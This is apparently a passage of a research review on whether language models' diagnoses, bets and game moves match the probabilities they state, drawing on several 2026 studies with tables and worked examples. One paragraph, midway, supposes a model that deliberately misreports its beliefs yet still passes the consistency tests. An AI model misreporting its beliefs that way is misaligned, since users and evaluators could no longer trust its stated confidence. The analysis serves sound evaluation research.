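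C is a penalty that depends only on how often the agent takes each action. It allows for random choice or a habit of declining. If the stated probability is this agent's true belief, two conditions follow.

#### The action must add no information

The agent forms a belief from the details of a case, and it needs only that belief and its preferences to calculate the average value of each action. If it forms the same belief about two patients, it is therefore as likely to choose a given action for one as for the other, even if one turns out to be ill and the other healthy. So among cases where the agent has the same belief, knowing its action can't help predict the outcome.

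Suppose a model states a 30% chance of illness for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them are ill. It diagnoses 40 patients as ill. Of those, 20 are ill (50%), compared with 10 of the other 60 (17%). A cautious agent that believed every patient had a 30% chance of being ill might diagnose more or fewer patients as ill, but it couldn't tell which ones were more likely to be ill. Yamin and colleagues prove that loss aversion and distorted weighting of probabilities can't explain such a result either, as long as they affect choices only through the agent's belief.

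A model can easily fail this condition for harmless reasons. If it rounds both 20% and 40% to 30% but acts on the more precise number, its actions will carry information that the stated number lacks. Random variation in the stated number has the same effect. Preferences that change from case to case can also make a model fail. A model might be more willing to diagnose older patients for reasons unrelated to its beliefs, and if older patients are ill more often, its choices will predict illness. The framework assumes that preferences don't change in this way and counts the extra information as part of the belief.

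#### Choices must move with the stated probability

The second condition comes from comparing the agent's choices at a lower probability p and a higher probability p′. Let d be how much more an action is worth if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. When the probability of illness rises from p to p′, the action's average value rises by (p′ − p) × d.

At p, the agent's mix of actions must be at least as good as the mix it uses at p′. At p′, the reverse must hold. Adding these two inequalities cancels the penalties and leaves

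(p′ − p) × (average d of the mix at p′ − average d of the mix at p) ≥ 0.

Since p′ is higher than p, the average d can't fall. As illness becomes more likely, the agent must move toward actions that are worth relatively more if the patient is ill. With only two actions, such as accepting and declining a bet, an agent trying to win must accept at least as often as before.

This condition is much weaker than the break-even rule, because the researchers don't assume which action is worth more in which outcome. They search for any values of d, on a scale from 0 to 1, that make the average rise. A model that accepted fewer bets as its stated probability rose would meet the condition, because its choices would suit an agent that wanted to lose.

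Both conditions are necessary, and together they are sufficient. If the data satisfy them, one can construct an agent of nearly this type that has the stated probabilities as its beliefs and behaves the same way.

### Results on four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on tasks about structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. For each task they drew 200 cases and repeated the questions five times. In one conversation the model gave a probability. In another, it said whether it could make a decision, and which diagnosis it would choose if it had to. The researchers converted these answers into one of three actions: diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer.

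All 16 combinations of task and model failed the first condition. The test estimates how much information the action adds about the outcome beyond the stated probability, and the 95% interval was above zero in every case. Recalibrating the stated probabilities to fit the actual frequencies didn't change this.

To measure the size of the failures, the researchers trained a program to predict the diagnosis from the stated probability alone, and then from both the probability and the action. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the squared prediction error. An asterisk marks the eight results whose 95% interval is entirely above zero.

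| Task | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, high | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4%* | 9.9%* | 22.4%* | 14.6%* |
| Crying | 6.3% | 6.9%* | −3.5% | 11.1%* |
| Fever | −0.1% | 1.9%* | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| Diabetes | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | about 30%* |

The average reduction was 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the other three models. The actions of those three therefore usually add little information beyond their stated probabilities, although heart disease is a clear exception. Half of the combinations show no clear gain, possibly because the first test can detect effects that are too weak to improve predictions.

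Llama's result on diabetes may be related to how unstable its stated probabilities are. Its answers to the same question varied by about 4 points from run to run. They moved by about 25 points when the prompt added that the model would be scored by squared error, though an honest forecaster would have had no reason to change its answer. A probability that depends so much on the prompt's wording is unlikely to reflect everything the model uses to choose a diagnosis.

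Smolin and Wilder checked the same condition using the latent belief instead of a single stated probability, and found that the remaining connection between actions and outcomes was typically small for capable models. We would expect this result if noise in individual answers caused part of the failures, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

For the second condition, the researchers sorted the cases into five groups by stated probability and measured the smallest rise in average d from one group to the next. Nine combinations had a 95% interval entirely above zero, so their choices moved strictly in one direction. Six, including all four for diabetes, had intervals that contained zero, so the data don't establish a strict rise for them. Only Llama on fever violated the condition, but the fall was about 1 point on a 100-point scale, and one violation that small among 16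 tests is weak evidence of a real reversal.

Llama's results on crying infants show how different the two conditions are. It had the largest steady rise of all 16 combinations, but its actions also revealed the most about the outcome beyond its stated probability. Its choices followed that probability closely but also used a lot of information not reflected in it.

These actions are diagnoses, and the prompts contain no odds, stakes or costs, so the results don't show whether a model would accept a bet at the right odds. The same tests would work on accepted and declined bets, but the model in the earlier example, which accepts only when the probability is above 70%, whatever the odds, could still pass both conditions.

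For the same reason, a model could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs, as Yamin and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose it always states half the probability it believes, so that 40% becomes 20% and 80% becomes 40%. The belief can still be worked out exactly from the stated number, so the model's actions add no information, and they still move with the stated number in the right direction. As with the earlier model that overstated its beliefs, bets on both sides could expose the misreporting if the model bet on its real beliefs. If it bet on the halved numbers instead, it would pass that test too.

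## Whether reasoning before the answer narrows the gap

Most current language models can write a chain of thought, or reasoning text before the answer. This could bring a model's bets closer to its stated probabilities in several ways. Careful reasoning could make each answer vary less from run to run. If a model states a probability and bets after the same reasoning text, both answers could be based on the same considerations. And if that text contains a probability, the model can calculate the bet from it. Evidence for one of these effects isn't evidence for the others.

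Reasoning first doesn't guarantee that a model's bets will match the probabilities it states. Smolin and Wilder let models reason before stating a probability and before betting, as did Pal and colleagues, and both groups still found mismatches. Neither experiment shows whether the mismatches would have been larger without the reasoning.

### One line of reasoning or two

In both experiments, the model reasons about the probability in one conversation and starts from scratch when it considers the bet. Smolin and Wilder measured how much this matters for stated probabilities in the experiment mentioned earlier, with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had each model write five independent texts reasoning about how likely the event was, without asking for a number. They then asked for the probability five times after each text, which gave 750 answers per model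 and domain.

Two answers about the same patient can differ because they follow different texts, or because the model continued the same text in different ways. Write τ² for the variance between texts and ω² for the variance among answers that follow one text. The share of the variation that comes from the choice of text is

τ² / (τ² + ω²),

and it was typically around one half. The other half may include differences in reasoning too, because the question about the probability again asks the model to reason before it gives a number.

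If a model's answers about a case have a standard deviation of 10 points and half of the variance comes from differences between the texts they follow, two answers that follow different texts differ by 11.3 points on average, and two that follow the same text differ by 8.0 points. Halving the variance therefore reduces the average gap by only about 30%.

If a model reasons separately before stating a probability and before deciding whether to bet, its two answers can conflict even if it always acts on its current estimate. Suppose the question is about a 70-year-old man. Before stating a probability, the model writes reasoning that emphasizes his age, and it states 30%. Before considering a bet at 4 to 1, it writes reasoning that emphasizes that he doesn't have diabetes, which leads to an estimate of 15%. The bet's break-even probability is 20%, so the model declines a bet that its stated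 probability would favor.

Suppose a model's probability estimates for a case are normally distributed with a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of 10 points, and it accepts a bet whenever its current estimate is above 20%. If the model writes separate reasoning texts before stating a probability and before betting, the bet matches the stated probability 57% of the time. If both answers follow the same text, and that text accounts for half of the variance in the estimates, the rate rises to 71%. Researchers could also average many stated probabilities, each with its own reasoning text. The average would be close to 25%, and the bet would match it 69% of the time, almost as often as with a shared text.

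Smolin and Wilder also tested the effect on decisions. The same two models wrote 20 texts per case, and the researchers put each text before all sixteen questions. They then used their latent-belief model to predict the thirteen decisions from the three probability answers, and vice versa. The predictions were generally better, sometimes substantially, when both sets of answers followed the same text. They were usually still better than chance when the texts differed, so a model's view of a case doesn't depend entirely on which text it writes.

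This is indirect evidence about betting, because the published score averages the predictions in both directions and only four of the thirteen decisions are bets. The score also measures only whether the predictions rank cases correctly. A model that accepts 4 to 1 bets only when its belief is above 30% could get a perfect score, although it should accept above 20%. Shared reasoning seems to reduce the noise between a probability and a decision, but this test can't show whether it corrects a threshold that is too high.

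Reasoning text can affect a model's choice more than the situation the model is supposed to be reasoning about. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through a text maze where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another in which the model had chosen a different move, then forced an immediate choice. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave the move that went with the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 60% to 67%, depending on where they cut the reasoning off. It gave the move it had originally made in the actual situation 13% to 17%. The first tenth of the borrowed reasoning was enough to produce this effect.

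Mistakes in the reasoning would therefore probably affect both the probability and the bet that follow it. If the model misreads a patient's history while reasoning, it could state a badly wrong probability and still bet in line with it.

### More reasoning compared with less

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* compares GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning effort on its four medical tasks. The first test measures whether a model's diagnosis contains information about the outcome that its stated probability leaves out. Adding the diagnosis reduced the prediction error by an average of 4.89% at high effort (95% interval 1.25% to 8.53%) and 6.15% at minimal effort (95% interval −1.22% to 13.52%). A smaller reduction means the stated probability left out less, so high effort did slightly better, but the intervals are too wide to show a difference.

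The second test measures whether the choices move in the right direction as the stated probability rises. The smallest step from one group of cases to the next (higher is better) averaged 0.063 at high effort and 0.052 at minimal effort. The averages have no published intervals, but the intervals for the two settings overlap on every individual task.

The table breaks this down by task. "Extra information" is the statistic from the first test, before any attempt to predict outcomes with it. It is zero when the action adds no information beyond the stated probability.

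| Task | Extra information, minimal | Extra information, high | Smallest step, minimal | Smallest step, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.145 | 0.075 | 0.104 | 0.059 |
| Crying | 0.223 | 0.190 | 0.050 | 0.059 |
| Fever | 0.145 | 0.094 | 0.053 | 0.103 |
| Diabetes | 0.019 | 0.046 | 0.000 | 0.031 |

For heart disease, high effort roughly halved the extra information, and the two intervals don't overlap. This is the best sign in the study that more reasoning helps. However, the smallest step for heart disease got worse, and for diabetes the extra information increased. A low score on extra information can also be misleading, because a model that gave every patient the same diagnosis would score zero, however poorly its stated probabilities reflected what it knew.

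More reasoning was associated with steadier probabilities. Of the four model settings in the study, GPT-5 at high effort changed its probabilities least when the prompt added that squared error would determine its score. But the model reasoned about the probability and the diagnosis in separate conversations. Reasoning longer in both gives it more chances to correct mistakes, but also to reach different conclusions about the same patient.

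#### Forcing a choice before the reasoning starts

Okcu and colleagues made a sharper comparison in their maze. They recorded 3,194 decisions that the model made after reasoning, and for each one they also forced a move before any reasoning. They trained a small program, called a probe, to read the model's belief about its position, the key and the door from its internal activations. They also inferred how much the model valued each position from the moves it made. Their belief-action gap is the value the model gives up by its move, compared with the best single move under the decoded belief:

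gap = average value of the best move − average value of the chosen move.

The gap fell 43%, from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. On situations outside the probe's training data, the gap fell from 0.316 to 0.199.

The gap can shrink without any improvement in the choices. Suppose the belief decoded by the probe places the model with certainty where moving left is worth 1 and moving right is worth 0. Moving right then gives up 1. If the decoded belief is instead split evenly between that place and its mirror image, each move is worth 0.5 on average, and moving right gives up nothing. The decoded beliefs did become vaguer after reasoning. In unseen situations, the exact position rated most likely by the probe was correct 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so part of the fall in the gap could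 come from a change in those values.

The beliefs in this comparison come from activations and the choices are moves in a maze, so it doesn't test whether reasoning brings bets closer to stated probabilities. None of the four studies above compares both stated probabilities and bets with and without reasoning. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* comes closer, because it ran small models with and without reasoning on decisions that included bets. But as described earlier, showing the models the payoffs shifted their stated probabilities about as much with reasoning or a worked example as without.

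A direct test would elicit the probability and the bet in separate conversations, with reasoning before both, neither or only one of them. The mixed conditions matter because a model's bets could match its stated probabilities perfectly without any reasoning if both came from the same crude guess. If reasoning improved that guess, allowing it before only one answer would create a mismatch. This would show that reasoning changes the model's estimate, and that the two answers agree only if both reflect the change.

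### Asking for less reasoning or a written confidence

Pal and colleagues varied the instructions about reasoning only in an experiment on defending answers. In this experiment, a model answers a question and a user then says the answer is wrong. A consistent model should keep its answer more often when its confidence is high. The researchers sort the questions into ten groups by confidence and calculate the rank correlation between confidence and how often the model keeps its answer. The correlation is +1 if this rate always rises with confidence and −1 if it always falls.

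The tests ran Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small on four sets of questions, with one of three instructions added to the system prompt, the general instructions a model receives before the conversation. The table shows the average change in the score, measured against confidence from token probabilities and from repeated sampling.

| Added instruction | Change, token-based | Change, sampling-based |
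|---|---|---|
| Stick to confident beliefs and be flexible about the others | +0.056 | +0.120 |
| Give a confidence from 0% to 100% at the end of the response | +0.009 | +0.192 |
| Answer briefly, without extended reasoning | +0.019 | +0.097 |

In the last row, models appear slightly more consistent with less reasoning, but the whole sampling-based gain comes from one set of questions, GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. Across the other three sets, the average sampling-based change is −0.02, and the gain from writing down a confidence falls from 0.19 to 0.08.

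Gemma accounts for much of the GPQA result. Its score there was 0.12 with the standard prompt and rose by 0.81, 0.85 and 0.86 under the three instructions. Three such different instructions are unlikely to have nearly the same large effect. More plausibly, the original score was unusually low by chance, since a rank correlation over ten groups has a standard error of about 0.33 when there is no real relationship.

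Models instructed to give a confidence state a number before the user challenges their answer, which resembles stating a probability before betting. But the researchers scored the models against token-based and sampling-based confidence, not against the percentage the model had just written, so the gain doesn't show that the models acted on that percentage. The decision to defend an answer also has no odds that would determine the right choice.

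### Acting on a probability already in the text

If a model calculates its bet from a probability already in the text, the bet may show only that the model can do the arithmetic. That would still be useful to anyone who wants the model to act on its stated probability. But when the small models in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* answered without reasoning, their decisions often contradicted a probability stated in the same reply.

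Games against an opponent provide a similar test with larger models. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b on three games. In the simplest, two players repeatedly choose action A or B, and the prompt lists the payoffs and all earlier moves. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability that the model has to estimate.

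A choice in such a game can be equivalent to a bet. Suppose action A pays 8 if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while action B always pays 4. Choosing A instead of B then gains 4 if the opponent plays A and loses 2 otherwise. This is a bet at 2 to 1 odds, so A is better on average if the opponent is more than one-third likely to play A. At 60%, A pays 5.6 on average, compared with 4 for B.

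The models often failed to act on beliefs that were accurate enough to improve their play. Sobotka and colleagues decoded each model's belief about its opponent from the model's activations and calculated the best response to that belief. In about 95% of games, that response would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama's play covered only 34.4% of the distance from random choice to the best possible play, and acting on its decoded belief would have closed 96.2% of the remaining distance. The same pattern held for the beliefs the models stated when asked.

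The researchers then wrote the decoded belief into the prompt. This changed the models' choices a great deal but didn't consistently raise their payoffs in any of the three games: the repeated game (2,000 trials), a form of poker (2,000 trials), and a game about finding a player with a hidden role (300 trials). A belief stated in the prompt can therefore strongly influence a model without leading it to the action that the belief supports.

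The answer format may explain part of the gap. The printed prompt for the repeated game allows only the letter of the action as an answer, so the model can't write out the comparison of average payoffs. The models also favored the letter A. They often gave A a probability above 90% when it was the best response, but gave B much less when B was best. Writing the belief into the prompt reduced this bias but didn't remove it. In their kidney-disease bets, Smolin and Wilder list accepting as option A, so the same bias would make models look more willing to bet and can't explain their reluctance.

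The inserted beliefs also came from a probe. A model might respond differently to a probability it had worked out and written itself, especially if it could then calculate the payoffs. Okcu and colleagues give a reason to doubt this, though only from three illustrative cases. In each, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a certain direction but chose to move that way.

The timing of a written probability may matter too. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and forced it to choose a move. In the median decision, its preferred move stopped changing 49% of the way through the text. In 753 decisions, the model also stated its choice explicitly in the text, and in nearly all of them its preference had settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. These shifts in preference had little to do with the model's reports about the maze, since any of its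 six reports about the current situation switched between correct and incorrect in only 14 of 682 changes in the preferred move.

A probability that a model writes near the end of its reasoning may therefore describe a choice it has already made. Later text can still change that choice. Even when the model's eventual move already had a probability of 95% or more, it switched to its second-favorite move in 62.5% of cases after the researchers added a sentence saying that move was correct. Asking for the probability at the start would show more clearly whether the choice follows from it, but the model would then have to state the number before thinking about the question.

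## Whether larger, more capable or better calibrated models agree more

A model's parameter count, general capability and calibration don't always go together, so a finding about one is weak evidence about the others. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, has more than five times as many parameters as Gemma 3 12B, but it gave sixteen readable answers in only 63% of Smolin and Wilder's Werewolf cases, compared with 98.8% for Gemma.

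### Parameter count

Comparing the three Gemma 3 models comes closest to testing size alone, because they share a developer and a generation. In Werewolf, the share of cases with sixteen readable answers rose with size, from 81.4% to 98.8% to 100%. This share measures how well the models followed formatting instructions, not whether their bets fit their stated probabilities. In the other two domains, all three models gave readable answers in every case.

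Smolin and Wilder report a trend across all nine models, ordered by a capability score from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. They don't discuss the three sizes as a group. Even if agreement rose at each step from 4 to 27 billion parameters, three models would fall into that order by chance one time in six.

Larger models did not clearly do better in the experiment where a user challenges the model's answer. On Pal and colleagues' scale from −1 to +1, GPT-4o mini scored slightly higher than GPT-4o (0.88 against 0.84), and Gemini 2.5 Flash higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.56 against 0.44). Mistral Small is much larger than Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B but did not clearly beat them. However, defending an answer isn't a bet, and OpenAI and Google haven't published the sizes of their models.

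### General capability

The evidence on capability is stronger. It comes from Smolin and Wilder, who predicted a model's decisions from its probability answers, and vice versa. Their main score, the concordance index, is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions rank correctly. For example, if a model accepts a bet on 30 of 100 patients and declines it on the other 70, there are 2,100 pairs of one accepted and one declined bet. A concordance of 0.9 means that the accepted bet had the higher predicted chance of acceptance in 1,890 of those pairs. Guessing would score 0.5.

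For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers. Less capable models scored much lower on both measures. If a model accepts half of its bets, always predicting a 50% chance of acceptance gives an average squared error of 0.25. Predictions that explain 60% of the variance have an error of 0.10, and those that explain 90% have an error of 0.025.

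A user normally sees one stated probability rather than sixteen answers. For the best models, that single number achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of the full inferred belief, measured as concordance above the 0.5 expected by chance. For example, if the full belief reaches a concordance of 0.90 and the single number reaches 0.87, the share is 0.37/0.40, or 92.5%. For weak models, the stated probability summarized the inferred belief much less well, and that belief was less closely related to the models' actions.

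Part of this trend could arise because more capable models are better at telling cases apart. The invented bettor with a 30% threshold for a 4 to 1 bet accepts 25% of the time when its belief is 20%, and 50% of the time when its belief is 30%. If half of its patients are at 20% and half at 30%, an observer who knows its beliefs exactly gets a concordance of only 0.63. If half are at 10% and half at 50%, it accepts 6% and 85% of the time, and the concordance rises to 0.90. The bettor handles the odds equally badly in both cases, but its bets are easier to predict when its beliefs are further apart.

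#### Predicting bets from other decisions

A stricter test puts the odds into the equation. It assumes that

logit Pr(accept) = α + β × (logit(z) − logit(τ)),

where z is the latent belief, τ is the break-even probability, and α and β are the same for every wording and payoff. This still allows general caution. With α = −1 and β = 2, the thresholds are about 8%, 15%, 29% and 45%, where the prompts imply 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%. But the thresholds have to move with the odds, and the equation leaves no room for a special reluctance to bet.

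Smolin and Wilder fitted this equation to decisions under two of the three wordings and predicted decisions under the third. To predict bets, for example, they fitted it only to decisions worded as probability thresholds or error costs. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases almost perfectly and explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance. The predictions remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder also excluded data from the domain they were predicting. For less capable models, such predictions were much worse than those in the original test.

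This is good evidence that the strongest of the nine models bet more consistently with their other answers. It doesn't show why, because a more capable model may also be newer, larger and trained differently.

### Forecasting skill and calibration

Pal and colleagues tested whether models that forecast better also bet more in line with their own probabilities. They measured forecasting on 127 Metaculus questions with known outcomes, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0). They grouped the same forecasts by probability to calculate calibration error. They measured consistency as the average distance in dollars between a model's bet and the best bet.

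The table shows the rank correlations across the seven models. A positive correlation means better forecasters, or better calibrated models, bet closer to their own probabilities.

| Measure of confidence and goal | Correlation with forecasting performance | Correlation with calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, linear | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Token probabilities, logarithmic | 0.64 | −0.25 |
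| Stated probabilities, linear | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Stated probabilities, logarithmic | 0.64 | 0.11 |

For stated probabilities, the correlation between a model's calibration and how closely it acts in line with its confidence is slightly positive. Both negative correlations come from token probabilities, and Pal and colleagues take them to imply that better calibrated models are more likely to act out of line with their confidence.

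Seven models can't settle the matter either way. If d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two measures, the rank correlation for seven models is

1 − (sum of d²)/56.

With only seven models, a single one can change the correlation a lot. If the two rankings matched except that the best forecaster placed the worst bets, its ranks would differ by 6 and every other model's by 1, and the correlation would fall from 1 to 0.25. If the rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.64 would occur about 14% of the time, and one at least as far from zero as −0.46 about 30%. The seven also include two versions of GPT-4o and two of Gemini 2.5, so they aren't independent cases.

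The calibration scores are noisy too. If 127 forecasts were spread evenly over ten groups, each group would have about 13, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show an average error of about 9 points by chance.

Another possible explanation for the correlations with performance is that moderate probabilities reduce the distance from the best bet. Suppose two models both bet $18.30 on Yes at a price of 0.454 under logarithmic utility. One stated 0.60, so its best bet is $26.70 and it is $8.40 away. The other stated 0.99, so its best bet is $98.20 and it is $79.90 away. Extreme probabilities also tend to worsen the Brier score, so the first model could look better on both measures even though the two placed the same bet. But the same effect should make calibration and consistency correlate, and the table shows no clear sign of that.

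Calibration could also improve while agreement gets worse. Suppose a model states 80% for events that happen 60% of the time, and bets as if it believed 80%. Its developer then trains it to state 60%, without changing how it bets. At a price of 70 cents it still buys Yes, although No is the better bet at its stated probability. Pal and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether anything like this happened to the models they tested.

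### Comparing ways of measuring confidence

Calibration also varies between methods of measuring confidence. The earlier comparison of stated probabilities with repeated sampling also covered token probabilities, which were far worse calibrated than stated probabilities but more consistent with the models' actions:

| Method | Average calibration error | Average consistency | Tasks in the consistency score |
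|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.428 | 0.472 | Betting, search tool, user challenge |
| Stated probabilities | 0.127 | 0.361 | Betting, search tool |
| Repeated sampling | 0.117 | 0.614 | User challenge, three open models |

The difference in tasks noted earlier accounts for part of this pattern. Only token probabilities were scored on the user challenge, where the seven models average 0.56. If the three tasks count equally toward the overall 0.472, token probabilities scored about 0.43 on the two shared tasks, betting and the search tool. Stated probabilities would then trail by about 0.07 on those tasks, rather than 0.11.

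Repeated sampling scored 0.61 and token probabilities scored 0.41 on the same task with the same three models. Sampling was the better calibrated method. The other matched comparison slightly favors the badly calibrated method, but this one favors the well calibrated method by a wider margin.

The consistency scores are also hard to average. Pal and colleagues convert betting distance to a scale where $0 scores +1 and $200 scores −1, while the other two tasks use rank correlations. On the betting scale, a model that refuses to bet when its best bet is $26.70 scores 0.73, which is higher than any average in the table, but a model that ignores its confidence would score about zero in the user challenge.

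### Reconciling the two studies

All four of Pal and colleagues' correlations with forecasting performance are positive, the same direction as Smolin and Wilder's trend with capability. The two studies conflict mainly on how well the strongest models do. GPT-4o often bet on the wrong side given its own probabilities, while GPT-5.6 Terra's decisions were easy to predict from its beliefs.

The studies have no model in common, so GPT-5.6 may be better than GPT-4o at betting in line with its stated probabilities. The tasks also differ, since only the market experiment forced the models to bet and showed them a crowd's forecast.

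The two scores could also differ for the same behavior. Suppose a model always bets as if the event were half as likely as it states. At a market price of 45%, it would buy No whether it stated 60% or 80%, because it would bet as if the probability were 30% or 40%. Both bets would count as mismatches. Smolin and Wilder's main test would still give the model a high score, because the curve is fitted to the relation between its stated probabilities and its bets. Only the model's thresholds, which they report separately, would reveal the problem. Running GPT-4o through the sixteen questions and GPT-5.6 Terra through the market experiment would show how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the tests.

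### Whether coherence goes with agreement

A model that bets on incoherent probabilities can lose money whatever happens, like the earlier one that bought tickets for both rain and dry weather. If it states 60% for each and pays 0.60 for each 1-unit ticket, it spends 1.20 and gets back 1. If it states 40% for each and sells both tickets at 0.40, it collects 0.80 and pays out 1. It loses 0.20 in both cases. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

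The model loses money because its bets agree with its stated probabilities. If it bet on a single coherent belief instead, nobody could exploit it this way, but its bets would then disagree with at least one of the numbers it stated. Let s be its stated probability of rain, n its stated probability of no rain, and q the probability of rain on which it bets. Then

|s − q| + |n − (1 − q)| ≥ |s + n − 1|.

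If a model states 60% for both an event and its complement, but its bets imply probabilities of q and 1 − q, the two gaps between stated and implied probabilities add up to at least 20 points for any q. A model with incoherent stated probabilities therefore either bets incoherently too or departs from what it states. Even coherent stated probabilities don't guarantee that the bets will agree with them.

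Yamin and colleagues also tested coherence in the models whose diagnoses they had compared with stated probabilities. They used the law of iterated expectation, which requires an overall probability to equal the weighted average of the subgroup probabilities. If a patient has a 40% chance of high blood sugar, and the chance of illness is 50% with it and 10% without it, the overall chance of illness must be 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%. A model that states 35% is off by 9 points, or about a quarter of its stated probability.

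The models typically had much larger errors of this kind than a statistical program trained on the actual frequencies, and none was consistently the best. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well here. Random variation in the several numbers used in each check adds to the error, and a comparison of two settings of GPT-5 with two other models can't rule out a moderate link between coherence and performance on the decision tests. But the comparison gives no reason to test coherence instead of the bets.

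#### Arbitrage against forecasts

More complicated sets of questions offer more ways to build a Dutch book. Suppose a model states a 50% chance that a stock will rise, a 30% chance that it will rise by more than 5%, and a 35% chance that it will rise by 5% or less. The last two should add up to 50%, but they total 65%. A trader can sell the model one ticket on each of the two smaller ranges, for 0.65 in total, and buy a ticket from it on any rise for 0.50. The payouts cancel, and the trader keeps 0.15.

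Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, searched for the most profitable combination of this kind. They asked models to forecast events generated from stock returns, then used linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find the largest profit a trader could guarantee. The calculation doesn't require knowing what happened. They found substantial incoherence, which grew when the events had richer logical relationships, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. Because the profit is calculated from the forecasts, it shows what a model would lose if it honored them, but not whether it would accept the bets. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes a limit on such losses as both a definition of understanding and a training objective.

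#### Newer models

Models from August and September 2026 still fail some coherence tests. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B and Jev 1.13. Jev is a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and its developer trained it for calibrated decisions. They asked each model whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not apply. Over 480 such pairs, the sum of Jev's two probabilities differed from 1 by an average of 6.4 percentage points. For Qwen, the average difference was 12.2 points for stated probabilities and 29.3 points for token probabilities.

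The inequality above implies that if Qwen bet on a coherent belief about each pair, its stated probabilities would differ from that belief by at least 6 percentage points on average. That gap is large enough for some bets to contradict its stated probabilities when the price is close to them.

Jev did worse with three possible labels. Exactly one label applied to each text, so its three separate probabilities should have added up to 1, but they added up to 1.14 on average, even though Jev had been trained for calibration. Li and colleagues also cite a study in which GPT-5 passed the simplest check of coherence, with its probabilities for an event and its opposite adding up almost perfectly to 1. GPT-5 was still among the models that did poorly on Yamin and colleagues' harder test.

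A model could pass every check and still give probabilities that aren't useful. If it gave each of the three labels a one-third probability of applying and a two-thirds probability of not applying, for every text, its probabilities would be coherent but give the user no information about any particular text. Li and colleagues didn't offer Jev or Qwen any bets, so their results don't show whether either model would act on the probabilities it gives.
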